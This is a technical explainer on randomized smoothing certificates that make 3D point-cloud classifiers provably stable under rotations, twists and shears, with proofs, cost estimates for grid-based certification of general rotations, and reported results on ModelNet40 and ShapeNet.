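# Randomized smoothing certificates for rotated 3D point clouds, audio and time series

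## Background: from noise on coordinates to noise on angles

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier's answers provably stable under small changes to the input. It runs an ordinary trained network, the *base classifier*, on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most frequent answer. This voting procedure is the *smoothed classifier*. The winning class's share of the votes determines a *certified radius*, which is how much the input can change without changing the smoothed classifier's answer, except with a small probability that the user chooses in advance.

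Researchers first developed randomized smoothing for images, adding random noise to every pixel. For 3D point clouds, audio and time series, the change of interest is often geometric, such as an object turning or a recording running faster. Such changes have very few parameters. A rotation about the vertical axis has only one, its angle, so smoothing can add noise to the angle instead of to each coordinate. This approach suits point clouds well because their coordinates can be rotated exactly, whereas a rotated image must be resampled onto its pixel grid.

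### Point clouds, PointNet and the datasets

A point cloud is an unordered set of N points in three-dimensional space, sampled from the surface of an object or measured by a laser scanner. It is stored as a table of N rows and three columns. Standard preprocessing centres the cloud and scales it into a ball of radius 1, which cancels any shift or change of size. It does not remove rotation, shearing, twisting or tapering. Chu, Li and Li (2022), whose *TPC* framework smooths over transformations of point clouds, point out that an attacker can make these changes just by moving or tilting the sensor.

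*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network that takes raw points as input, computes features for each point and keeps the maximum of each feature over the whole cloud, so the order of the points does not affect the output. The network is still in use, for example as one of the ten architectures in the robustness benchmark of *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2026).

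Most of the experiments use ModelNet40, a collection of clean, complete, computer-drawn objects in 40 categories. It contains 12,311 models, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing, according to *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025). By 2019 classifiers reached about 92% accuracy on it. That year, *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (Uy, Pham and colleagues, 2019) introduced ScanObjectNN, built from scans of real rooms to show how much harder the task becomes with background clutter and missing parts. It holds 2,902 objects in 15 categories. PointNet scored 68.2% on its hardest variant, according to a table in *Adaptive Channel Encoding for Point Cloud Analysis* (2021). Published sizes of that variant disagree. *Let Images Give You More* (2022) lists 11,416 training and 2,882 test clouds, while Zhou and colleagues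 list 2,048 and 881. Percentages on ScanObjectNN are therefore comparable only between papers that use the same split.

### The Gaussian theorem

The certificates for point clouds build on a theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved for Gaussian noise. Let f be the base classifier and x an input, written as a list of numbers. Add to every number an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let f classify the result. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give. Suppose that f gives class A with probability at least pA, and each other class with probability at most pB, where pA is the larger of the two. Then g(x + δ) = A for every change δ whose Euclidean length is less than

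R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 1.16. The Euclidean length of δ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a point cloud, this measures the total displacement over all points.

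The proof considers the worst base classifier compatible with the given probabilities. Shifting the input by δ moves the centre of the noise by δ without changing its shape. Among all two-class classifiers that return A with probability pA before the shift, the one whose probability of A drops most has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. After the shift, it returns A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA). The radius is tight because for any longer δ, some base classifier with the same probabilities makes the prediction of g change. The proof doesn't depend on the architecture of f, so the theorem holds for networks that take points as input as well as those that take pixels.

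### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. They first classify 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the candidate class A. They then classify n = 100,000 new, independent copies and use the number of votes for A, k, to compute a one-sided lower confidence bound on pA. This is usually the Clopper-Pearson bound, the value of p at which k or more votes would occur with probability α. They set pB = 1 − pA, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA), and abstain if the bound on pA does not exceed one half. With α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large.

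Using a lower bound on pA instead of the raw vote share reduces the certified radius. If 990 of 1,000 copies vote for A, the raw share of 0.99 would give a radius of 2.33σ, but the bound is about 0.976, which gives 1.98σ. Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because n identical answers only prove that pA is at least α^(1/n). At α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is about 2.5σ for 1,000 votes and 3.8σ for 100,000. Chu and colleagues use 1,000 votes when a single estimate suffices.

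A larger σ raises the largest radius that can be certified but destroys more of the input. The base classifier also has to work on noisy inputs, so Cohen and colleagues train it with noise of the same σ. They report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and with a certificate that covers a stated range of changes. In 2019, they reached 49% on the ImageNet image collection at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 12% at radius 3 with σ = 1.

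### Why coordinate noise does not reach a rotation

Applying the theorem directly to a point cloud means adding noise to all 3N coordinates, which is called *coordinate smoothing*. It covers any small displacement of the points, including one caused by a rotation, but even a small rotation can cause a large total displacement. A rotation by an angle θ moves a point at distance r from the axis by 2r sin(θ/2). If all N points lie at distance 1, the total displacement is 2 sin(θ/2) × √N. For 10° and 256 points, this is 2 sin(5°) × 16, or about 2.8.

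Chu and colleagues report their coordinate certificates at radii of 0.05 and 0.1, with a certified accuracy of 77.3% at 0.1 for 256 points. In the worst case, a displacement of 0.1 corresponds to a rotation of 0.36°. Real objects have many points closer to the axis, but a 10° rotation still produces a displacement well above 0.1. The displacement is 2.3 for points spread evenly over a sphere, and 1.4 if every point is half as far from the axis as in the worst case.

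A larger σ does not help either. Because of the ceiling on the radius, certifying a radius of 2.8 takes a σ of at least 0.73 with 100,000 unanimous votes and at least 1.13 with 1,000. The object fits inside a ball of radius 1, so adding that much noise to every coordinate leaves little of it to recognize. Denser clouds help the classifier somewhat. At radius 0.1, Chu and colleagues certify 61.9% with 16 points, 70.8% with 64 and 77.3% with 256. But going from 16 to 256 points can also quadruple the displacement from a given rotation.

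The same mismatch separates two bodies of work that are both called certified robustness for point clouds. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) defends against an attacker who adds, deletes or arbitrarily moves a limited number of points. The base classifier votes on many random subsets of the cloud, most of which contain no tampered point if the subsets are small. With subsets of 16 points, *PointGuard* reaches 69.7% certified accuracy on ModelNet40 against 30 arbitrarily modified points, where coordinate smoothing certifies nothing. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random subsets with a hash function that assigns each point to one of 400 separate sub-clouds according to its coordinates. An added or deleted point then affects one sub-cloud and a moved point at most two, so counting votes gives a guarantee with no probability of error. *PointCert* reaches 79% certified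 accuracy against up to 50 perturbed points in clouds of up to 10,000. Neither guarantee covers rotations, which move practically every point. Conversely, as Zhang and colleagues note, certificates against rotations and similar transformations do not cover an attacker who places points arbitrarily.

FreqCert, which Zhou and colleagues published in March 2026, comes closer to coordinate smoothing because it lets every point move and limits the total displacement. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and applies the graph Fourier transform, which decomposes the cloud into coarse and fine patterns over these links. It then sorts the points into 32 overlapping frequency bands, draws a sub-cloud of 128 points for each band and takes a majority vote. On ModelNet40, with 1,024 points per object, the certificates reach a displacement of about 0.12, which corresponds to a worst-case rotation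 of roughly 0.2°. The guarantee requires the assignment of points to bands to stay mostly the same, and it also requires the base classifier to keep its answer on each slightly moved sub-cloud. The second condition is needed because a small rotation preserves all distances between points, and so leaves the bands unchanged, but still alters the coordinates in every sub-cloud.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise is a poor fit for point clouds because coordinate smoothing at σ = 0.5 certified no test cloud beyond a radius of 0.02 in their comparison with FreqCert. This is hard to accept as a general claim because Chu and colleagues obtained 77.3% at 0.1, although the networks and cloud sizes differ. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.02 corresponds to a lower bound of 51.6% on the winning vote, so the network in the comparison barely held a majority on any cloud. Noise too strong for the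 network, or too little training on noise, would produce this result. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier and any fixed number of points.

### Noise on the angle, and when it composes

*Parameter smoothing* avoids the problem by randomizing the transformation. Write φ(x, α) for the cloud x after a transformation with parameter α, for example a rotation by α degrees about the vertical axis. The smoothed classifier draws random angles ε from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, now in degrees, and takes the vote over φ(x, ε). If an attacker has already rotated the cloud by α, the vote runs over φ(φ(x, α), ε), which equals φ(x, α + ε) because rotations about the same axis add up. The attack therefore shifts the centre of the noise by α without changing its shape, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies with one angle in place of 3N coordinates. The radius formula stays the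 same and gives a radius in degrees. The number of points no longer appears in it. On ModelNet40, Chu and colleagues could certify even a full turn about a fixed axis for most test clouds.

Everything here depends on what happens when two transformations follow one another. Chu and colleagues classify transformations accordingly.

A family of transformations is *additive* if applying one after another adds their parameters, so that φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, α + β). For example, turning an object by 10° and then by 20° about the vertical axis is the same as turning it by 30°. The Gaussian theorem applies directly to additive families.

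A family is *composable* if applying two of its transformations in succession always equals applying a single member of the family, whose parameter may depend on α and β in a more complicated way. Every additive family is composable, but some composable families, such as rotations about arbitrary axes, are not additive. For example, a turn of 10° about the x-axis followed by 10° about the y-axis equals one rotation of about 14.1°. Its axis tilts about 3.5° out of the plane containing x and y, to one side or the other depending on the order of the two turns. If the parameters added, the axis would lie in that plane, midway between x and y. An attack by such a rotation changes the shape of the noise distribution as well as its centre, so the simple radius formula no longer applies.

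Tapering is *non-composable*. It scales the x and y coordinates of each point by 1 + θz, where z is the height, so the object widens towards one end. Two tapers with θ = 0.5 multiply these coordinates by (1 + 0.5z)², which is 2.25 at z = 1 and 0.25 at z = −1. A single taper would need θ = 1.25 to match the first value and θ = 0.75 to match the second, so no single taper matches both. Chu and colleagues call such families *indirectly composable*, since the difference between two tapered clouds is still a displacement of the points, which coordinate smoothing can cover if it is small enough. This brings back the narrow radii of coordinate noise, and the certificate takes more computation because it tests many parameters one by one.

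### Guarantees for clean inputs and for received inputs

A certified radius applies to one particular cloud. In a benchmark, the evaluator has the clean test cloud x and computes its radius offline, before any attack. The certificate guarantees that g gives the same answer for x and φ(x, α), whichever α within the radius an attacker later picks. Chu and colleagues state their certification goal in this form. Certified accuracy and the *certified ratio* both count such offline guarantees over a test set. The certified ratio is the share of test inputs with a guaranteed answer, correct or not, so it is never lower than the certified accuracy, and papers that report only one of them are easy to misread.

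A deployed system receives a cloud x′, which may be the clean cloud x or φ(x, α) with an unknown α, so it can compute a radius only around x′. The certificate guarantees that if someone altered the cloud by less than this radius, the unaltered cloud would have received the same answer. The system has no label for the cloud, so the guarantee covers only the stability of the answer.

For an additive family, the same calculation gives both guarantees. Rotating x′ by −α restores x exactly, so a radius around x′ that exceeds the size of α also covers x. No taper can undo another taper, because that requires dividing by 1 + θz, which no taper does. A certificate for all mild tapers of x′ therefore may not cover the clean cloud. Rotating an image back also fails to restore its original pixels, because of interpolation error, the difference between resampling twice and resampling once by the combined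 rotation.

The offline guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g, but a deployed system can only estimate g's answer from a vote over a finite number of noisy samples. For an altered cloud near the edge of the radius, this vote may be almost tied. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit this to make the system abstain most of the time, even on inputs for which g is provably stable.

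## Rotation, twisting and shearing about one fixed axis

Rotation, twisting and shearing about a fixed axis are all additive, so random noise on their parameters gives a certificate directly. Take the vertical z-axis through the centre of the cloud. Each transformation moves every point (x, y, z) separately:

- *z-rotation* by an angle θ gives (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z).
- *z-twist* by θ gives (x cos(θz) − y sin(θz), x sin(θz) + y cos(θz), z).
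- *z-shear* by two numbers θ₁ and θ₂ gives (x + θ₁z, y + θ₂z, z).

A rotation turns every point by the same angle, while a twist turns each point by an angle proportional to its height. A twist of 20° turns a point at height 1 by 20° and a point at height −1 by 20° the other way, so the two ends of the object turn by 40° relative to each other. A shear slides each horizontal slice sideways in proportion to its height. A shear of 0.2 tilts a vertical edge by about 11°.

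### Why the parameters add

For rotation, additivity follows from the angle-sum formulas of trigonometry. Rotate a point by α and then by β. Its new x-coordinate is

(x cos α − y sin α) cos β − (x sin α + y cos α) sin β = x cos(α + β) − y sin(α + β),

which is the x-coordinate after one rotation by α + β. The y-coordinate works the same way.

For a twist, the angles α and β become αz and βz. The first twist leaves z unchanged, so the second acts at the same height and the total angle is αz + βz = (α + β)z, which is a single twist by α + β. For a shear, the two sideways shifts α₁z and β₁z add up to (α₁ + β₁)z, again because z stays the same. A rotation about a tilted axis between the two steps would change z, and this argument would not hold.

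The position of a rotation axis makes no difference, because turning a cloud about a vertical line away from its centre only adds a shift, which the standard preprocessing removes when it centres the cloud. A twist can move the centre of the cloud sideways. If a system centres the cloud again after the attack, the next twist turns the points about a different line, and the parameters no longer add exactly. The certificate for twisting therefore covers a cloud that an attacker twists after preprocessing. A shear can push points out of the unit ball, so a second preprocessing step would shrink the cloud. This does no harm if the base classifier rescales its own input, because shearing and rescaling give the same result in either order.

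### Proof of the certificate

For a fixed point cloud x, let F(t) = f(φ(x, t)) be the base classifier's output after the transformation φ with parameter t. F's only input is t, which is one number for a rotation or twist and two numbers for a shear.

The vote on x runs over F(ε) with Gaussian noise ε. After an attack by α, additivity turns it into a vote over F(α + ε). Both votes smooth F, one around 0 and the other around α, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues guarantees the same answer as long as ‖α‖ is below the Gaussian radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA) for pB = 1 − pA. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this for every additive family. They use "composable" for the property that Chu and colleagues call "additive".

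With a single parameter, the flat decision boundary of the worst-case classifier is a cut-off at σΦ⁻¹(pA). An attack by a positive α multiplies the probability density at each parameter value t by exp((αt − α²/2)/σ²). This factor increases with t, so the function F that loses the most votes for class A returns A for every t below the cut-off and another class above it. For a shear, the same argument applies along the direction of the attack in the plane of θ₁ and θ₂.

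For example, 1,000 unanimous votes give a lower bound of 0.9931 on pA at 99.9% confidence, and so a radius of about 2.46σ. Covering every rotation up to ±20° requires a σ of about 8°, and covering ±180° requires about 73°. With 100,000 unanimous votes, a σ of 47° would cover ±180°.

With a σ of 73°, about 22% of the random angles exceed 90° in one direction or the other, so the base classifier must recognize the object from almost any side. If 10 of the 1,000 votes go to other classes, the radius drops from 180° to about 145°.

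### What the circle changes

The Gaussian proof treats angles as points on a line, but a rotation by 350° is the same as a rotation by −10°, so the function F must repeat every 360°. The proof's worst case, with class A below a cut-off and another class above it, therefore cannot occur for a rotation, and the formula underestimates how stable the vote is.

The gap is very large when σ is large. At σ = 180°, the random angles wrap around the circle almost evenly, so no rotation can change the probability of any class by more than about 0.9 percentage points. A pA of 0.51 is therefore enough to prove that the answer holds for every z-rotation, while the Gaussian formula gives a radius of only 4.5° for the same pA.

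*3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) draws rotation angles from a uniform distribution because angles beyond ±180° are redundant. If the angles are uniform between −λ and λ, the certified radius is λ(pA − pB). *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) used this formula earlier for image deformations, and credits the result for uniform noise to Yang and colleagues (2020).

The formula follows from the overlap of two intervals. An attack of size α shifts the interval [−λ, λ] to [α − λ, α + λ]. This removes a strip of length α at one end and adds a strip of the same length at the other, each with probability α/(2λ). In the worst case, the classifier returns A for every angle in the removed strip and B for every angle in the added one. A's lead over B then shrinks by α/λ, so A stays ahead as long as α < λ(pA − pB).

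If λ is 180°, the two strips contain the same rotations, because the angles between 180° and 180° + α repeat those between −180° and −180° + α. The vote over F(α + ε) therefore has the same distribution as the vote over F(ε), and the smoothed classifier is invariant to every z-rotation, whatever pA is. The uniform formula still gives a finite radius, which is 177.5° for 1,000 unanimous votes and only 18° if pA is 0.55 and pB is 0.45.

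When smoothing covers the full circle, certification only requires identifying the winning class. With 1,000 votes and 99.9% confidence, about 550 votes for one class are enough. The invariance holds for the exact probabilities, so two finite samples can give different winners if the vote is close. The base classifier must also work well at every angle, and the smoothed classifier cannot distinguish classes that differ only in which way an object faces. Averaging over all 3D rotations extends the same idea to every axis.

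Twists and shears do not wrap around. A twist of 360° returns a point at height 1 to its place but turns a point at height 0.5 by only half a circle. A shear has no largest value. For both, the noise has to cover a limited range, and the finite radius restricts which twists and shears the certificate covers.

### Twist combined with rotation

An attacker can also twist and rotate the same object. With a twist of α₁ and a rotation of α₂, a point at height z turns by α₁z + α₂. A second twist of β₁ and rotation of β₂ bring the total angle to (α₁ + β₁)z + (α₂ + β₂). The parameters therefore add, and the order of twisting and rotating does not matter.

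The two parameters usually need different amounts of noise. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation for the twist and σ₂ the one for the rotation. Dividing each parameter by its own standard deviation turns the noise into standard Gaussian noise in two dimensions. The attack has the coordinates α₁/σ₁ and α₂/σ₂ on this new scale, so the Gaussian theorem with σ = 1 gives

√((α₁/σ₁)² + (α₂/σ₂)²) < ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

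The certified combinations fill an ellipse. Chu and colleagues' corollary for twist with rotation has an extra factor σ on the right-hand side, which must be an error because their general theorem for additive transformations has no such factor. Fischer and colleagues' 2020 paper proves a more general form that allows correlated noise on different parameters, and this form also has only the factor ½. Setting σ₁ = σ₂ = σ confirms the error, because the formula without the extra σ then reduces to the ordinary radius, while the extra factor would produce σ².

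To certify every combination of a twist up to ±50° and a rotation up to ±5°, the ellipse must contain the corners of the rectangle formed by these two ranges. With 1,000 unanimous votes, σ₁ = 28.7° and σ₂ = 2.9° are just enough. A larger σ₂ allows a smaller σ₁. If σ₂ is 73°, σ₁ can fall to 20.3°, the value required to certify the twists alone.

Drawing the rotation uniformly from the full circle, and adding Gaussian noise only to the twist, gives a stronger certificate. The attacker's rotation then has no effect on the vote, and the attacker's twist shifts only the mean of the twist noise. The certificate therefore covers every rotation combined with every twist below σ₁Φ⁻¹(pA). The radius does not shrink if the base classifier keeps the same pA when objects face in all directions.

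### Results for whole objects

In 2022, Chu and colleagues tested their certificates on a fixed random subset of the ModelNet40 test set, using PointNet with 64 points per object. For each transformation, they trained base classifiers on randomly transformed copies of the training objects and used consistency regularization, which penalizes different predictions for different random versions of the same input. This training helps certification because the certified radius grows quickly as the vote approaches unanimity. The certificates hold with 99.9% confidence.

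The table also includes results for CurveNet, a newer network that gathers information along sequences of neighbouring points. All figures are percentages.

| Transformation | Range | Certified accuracy, PointNet | Certified ratio, PointNet | Certified accuracy, CurveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rotation | ±20° | 84.2 | 99.0 | – |
| z-rotation | ±60° | 83.8 | 98.1 | – |
| z-rotation | ±180° | 81.3 | 95.2 | 85.4 |
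| z-twist | ±20° | 83.8 | 100.0 | – |
| z-twist | ±60° | 80.1 | 95.6 | – |
| z-twist | ±180° | 64.3 | 77.5 | 86.2 |
| z-shear | 0.03 | 83.4 | 98.6 | – |
| z-shear | 0.1 | 82.2 | 97.1 | – |
| z-shear | 0.2 | 77.7 | 91.8 | 87.8 |
| z-twist with z-rotation | ±20°, ±1° | 78.9 | 96.5 | – |
| z-twist with z-rotation | ±20°, ±5° | 78.5 | 96.0 | – |
| z-twist with z-rotation | ±50°, ±5° | 76.9 | 95.0 | – |

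For small ranges, most of the lost accuracy comes from ordinary classification errors. At a twist of ±20°, every test cloud has a stable answer, but 16.2% of the answers are wrong. The share of stable but wrong answers stays between 13% and 16% for all the single transformations in the table. A better base classifier would therefore help more at these ranges than a tighter certificate. Even so, the 83.8% of clouds with stable and correct answers at ±20° is far above the 20.3% that Chu and colleagues list for DeepG3D, a deterministic verifier.

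Widening the range from ±20° to ±180° lowers the score by 2.9 points for rotation and 19.5 points for twisting. Unlike a rotation, a twist distorts the object by changing the distances between its points. Under the Gaussian formula, certifying ±180° with 1,000 votes requires a σ of at least 73° in both cases. For a twist, this noise turns the top and bottom of the object in opposite directions, and PointNet often fails to recognize the distorted shape.

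With CurveNet, certified accuracy for a twist of ±180° is 86.2%, nearly 22 points higher than with PointNet and slightly higher than CurveNet's result for rotation. PointNet's low figure is therefore due more to the network than to the smoothing method. CurveNet may do better because, unlike PointNet, it uses the arrangement of neighbouring points, which a twist changes less than the overall shape.

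Adding a ±1° rotation to the ±20° twist lowers the certified accuracy by 4.9 points, but extending the rotation to ±5° lowers it by only another 0.4. This pattern is probably due to a difference in training, because Chu and colleagues trained for each transformation separately. The size of the rotation cannot explain it.

Certified accuracy generally rises with the number of points in the cloud. For z-rotation up to ±180°, it rises from 73.6% with 16 points to 81.3% with 64 and 84.6% with 512, then falls slightly to 83.8% with 1,024. For ±3°, it reaches 90.5% with 1,024 points. The gain comes from the base classifier, which recognizes denser clouds better and gives the top class a larger share of the votes.

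Inference is also fast. Chu and colleagues report an average time per cloud of 3.1 milliseconds for z-rotation, 3.5 for z-shear and 3.8 for z-twist, each at its largest range. Twist with rotation takes 5.3 milliseconds.

### Labelling the parts of an object

In part segmentation, a network labels every point with the part it belongs to, such as the wing or tail of an aeroplane. The usual benchmark is ShapeNet, with objects from 16 categories and 50 part labels. The transformations move the points but keep their order, so each point's label is the output of an ordinary classifier, and the proof above applies unchanged. A single set of random transformations is enough for all the points.

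Chu and colleagues trained a segmentation version of PointNet with 64 points and measured the share of points with a correct and certified label. The share was 87.8% for z-rotation up to ±5°, 86.1% for ±10° and 70.8% for ±180°. It was 86.1% for a shear of 0.2 and 74.5% for a twist of ±180°. At ±180°, the share was therefore higher for twisting than for rotation, the reverse of the result for PointNet on whole objects. This may be because a twist hardly moves the points near the middle height, so their positions still indicate which part they belong to.

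If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is up to 6.4% for 64 points. For 2,048 points, the same bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. This matters when someone relies on all the labels of one object together. The average over points is barely affected, since wrong certificates can raise it by at most 0.1 percentage points in expectation.

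Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, solve it with a procedure called SegCertify. It works in three steps:

1. As in Cohen and colleagues' procedure, the network labels one set of randomly altered clouds to pick a candidate label for each point, and a second set to count the votes for it.
2. For each point, a statistical test checks whether the true probability of the candidate exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.75.
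3. The Holm correction adjusts all the tests together. It sorts the N p-values, compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. Here α is the allowed chance of any error in the whole cloud.

Points that pass receive their label, and the procedure abstains on the rest. All labelled points share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ). Abstaining is essential because points on the border between two parts often change their label under noise. If a method had to certify every point, one such point would make it fail on the whole object.

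The correction only slightly raises the number of votes a point needs. With 2,048 points, 1,000 votes, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.0001, a point needs about 820 votes to pass even the strictest comparison, compared with about 800 without any correction.

Fischer and colleagues applied SegCertify to rotations of 100 ShapeNet objects, each with 2,048 points and their surface normals as input. Without smoothing, the network labelled 77% of the points correctly. With σ = 0.125 radians, 69% of the points had a correct and certified label, and the procedure abstained on 16%. The certified radius was 0.085 radians, or about 5°. With σ = 0.25 radians, the radius doubled to about 10°, but the share of points with a correct and certified label fell to 61% and abstentions rose to 26%. Processing one object took about 74 seconds.

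Chu and colleagues describe these as certificates for rotation about a fixed axis, but the experiment draws three random angles, which together can specify any 3D rotation. Fischer and colleagues state the guarantee for all three angles, relying on their 2020 theorem. That theorem requires that applying two transformations in a row be equivalent to applying one with the summed parameters. The three angles of a general rotation don't meet this condition, so the guarantee does not follow from the theorem.

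A fixed-axis certificate follows if the three angles describe successive turns about the x-, y- and z-axes, as is common. If the random rotation starts with a turn about the x-axis, an attack about that axis comes directly before this turn, and the two angles add. The attack shifts the mean of one random angle and leaves the other two unchanged, so the one-dimensional proof holds with the same radius. The figures of 69% and 61% are then valid for rotations about whichever axis comes first.

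In the same study, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 on every coordinate gave the same network a certified accuracy of 74% at τ = 0.75. The radius was again 0.17, but here it limited the total displacement of all 2,048 points. If every point lies at distance 1 from the axis, a rotation of 0.2° reaches this limit. With noise on the angles, the radius of 0.17 radians covers almost 10°, about 45 times as much, but accuracy was 13 points lower. Fischer and colleagues had trained this network on coordinate noise and not on rotations, which probably explains part of the loss. Chu and colleagues trained for rotation and certified 86.1% at ±10°, although with much smaller clouds and a different network.

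## Rotation about any axis

A certificate for z-rotation does not cover an object that tips over. A certificate that covers tipping must allow the attacker to choose both the axis and the angle. Chu and colleagues call rotation about any axis *general rotation* and describe it by a unit vector along the axis and an angle θ. General rotations are composable but not additive, so the simple Gaussian certificate does not apply.

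### Two turns of 10°

Rotations about different axes cannot in general be combined by adding their parameters, because the result depends on the order of the rotations, while a sum is the same in any order. For example, a 10° turn about the x-axis leaves the point (1, 0, 0) in place, and a 10° turn about the y-axis then moves it to (0.985, 0, −0.174). In the opposite order, the same two turns move the point to (0.985, 0.030, −0.171).

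The angle θ₃ of the combined rotation depends on the angle ω between the two axes:

cos(θ₃/2) = cos(θ₁/2) cos(θ₂/2) − cos ω sin(θ₁/2) sin(θ₂/2).

If the axes coincide, ω is 0 and the formula reduces to the additive case, θ₃ = θ₁ + θ₂. For two 10° turns about perpendicular axes, it gives 14.1°, as in the earlier example. The effect of the order grows quickly with the angles. Swapping the order of two perpendicular turns changes the result by a rotation of 1.7° if each turn is 10°, and by 120° if each is 90°.

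### How an attack distorts the noise

A *rotation vector* points along the axis of rotation, and its length is the rotation angle. Gaussian noise on its three entries produces a round cloud of vectors centred on zero. If combining two rotations simply added their vectors, an attack of 10° about the x-axis would shift every vector in the cloud by (10°, 0, 0), and the proof for additive families would apply.

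The attack shifts each vector differently. If the random rotation is 60° about the y-axis, combining it with the attack gives the vector (9.1°, 59.8°, −5.2°), whereas adding the two vectors would give (10°, 60°, 0°). For a random rotation of −60°, the result is (9.1°, −59.8°, 5.2°). The attack therefore moves opposite parts of the cloud of vectors in opposite directions along the z-axis, so it twists the cloud as well as shifting it.

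The Gaussian radius relies on a flat decision boundary, which requires the ratio of the probability densities after and before the attack to be constant on parallel planes. For general rotations, this ratio is constant on curved surfaces whose shape depends on the attack, and the Gaussian formula no longer gives the probability on either side of them. Chu and colleagues call the attacked noise a "bizarre distribution" and do not smooth over random rotations.

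### Covering axes and angles with a grid

Coordinate noise alone covers only tiny rotations. With σ = 0.1 and a lower bound of 0.9 on pA, the radius is 0.128, which covers a rotation of about 0.9° if all 64 points lie at distance 1 from the axis. In an experiment in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022), the certified accuracy of ordinary coordinate smoothing fell almost to zero for clouds with an added rotation of 2°.

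A small radius is still useful if the evaluator computes it at many places. To certify every rotation up to an angle R, Chu and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Choose a grid of axes and angles, so that every rotation up to R is close to a grid rotation.
2. Turn the cloud by each grid rotation, take a vote with coordinate noise and compute the Gaussian radius around the turned cloud.
3. Issue a certificate if all the turned clouds receive the same class A and every radius exceeds the *covering error*, the largest possible distance between a rotated cloud and the nearest one on the grid.

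Chu and colleagues call this distance the "interpolation error", although it involves no resampling. The certificate holds because any rotation the attacker chooses produces a cloud within the covering error of some grid cloud. The rotated cloud therefore lies inside that grid cloud's certified radius and receives class A.

As with z-rotation, a certificate computed around a received cloud also covers the clean cloud, because the inverse of a rotation is a rotation by the same angle about the reversed axis.

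### The covering error

Let θ and θⱼ be the angles of the attacker's rotation and of a nearby grid rotation, and let ω be the angle between their axes. Because rotations preserve distances, the distance between the two rotated clouds equals the distance between the original cloud x and a copy turned by the difference of the two rotations. If this difference has angle θ′, it moves a point at distance r from the origin by at most θ′r, and the whole cloud by at most θ′‖x‖. Here ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the whole cloud, which is at most √N for N points in the unit ball.

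The formula for combined rotations gives

cos(θ′/2) = cos((θ − θⱼ)/2) − (1 − cos ω) sin(θ/2) sin(θⱼ/2).

Suppose that the two angles differ by at most δ and the two axes by at most ε, all in radians. The right-hand side is then at least 1 − δ²/4 − ε²R²/8. Since arccos(1 − u) is at most (π/2)√u for u between 0 and 1, it follows that

θ′ ≤ π √(δ²/4 + ε²R²/8).

A whole number M sets the fineness of the grid. Chu and colleagues place M angles between 0 and R, so any angle in that range is within δ = R/(2M) of one of them. They place the axes as points on a sphere, with πM circles of latitude and 2πM sin(a) points on the circle at angle a from the pole. Neighbouring points are then about 1/M apart, both along and between the circles, and any axis is within ε = √2/(2M) of one on the grid.

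With these spacings, δ²/4 and ε²R²/8 both equal R²/(16M²). Their sum is R²/(8M²), so the covering error is at most

√2 · π · R‖x‖/(4M),

or about 1.11 R‖x‖/M. Doubling M halves this bound. But the sphere takes about 4πM² axes, each with M angles, so the grid contains about 4πM³ rotations and doubling M makes it eight times larger.

### What the grid costs

The table shows the grid needed with σ = 0.1 and pA = 0.9 at every grid rotation, if all points lie at distance 1 from the origin. These two values are only examples, since Chu and colleagues do not report the σ or the grid size of their experiments.

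| Largest rotation R | M, 64 points | Grid rotations, 64 points | M, 1,024 points | Grid rotations, 1,024 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 7 | 4,300 | 25 | 196,000 |
| 10° | 13 | 28,000 | 49 | 1.5 million |
| 15° | 19 | 86,000 | 73 | 4.9 million |
| 180° | 218 | 130 million | 872 | 8.3 billion |

Tripling R makes the grid about 27 times larger, before rounding. Increasing the point cloud from 64 to 1,024 points multiplies ‖x‖ by 4 and makes the grid about 64 times larger. For z-rotation, the number of votes does not depend on the angle or the number of points.

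Each grid rotation needs its own vote, and Chu and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies per vote. For 64 points and 15°, a single object takes about 860 million runs of the network. The votes depend on the object, so each new object needs all of these runs again.

All the radii must also be valid together. For a total failure probability of 0.1%, each of the 86,000 votes can have a failure probability of only about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. This stricter confidence level adds little computation. To prove that pA is at least 0.9, class A needs about 9,160 of the 10,000 samples in a vote, compared with about 9,090 if there were only one grid rotation. Almost all the extra computation comes from the number of votes.

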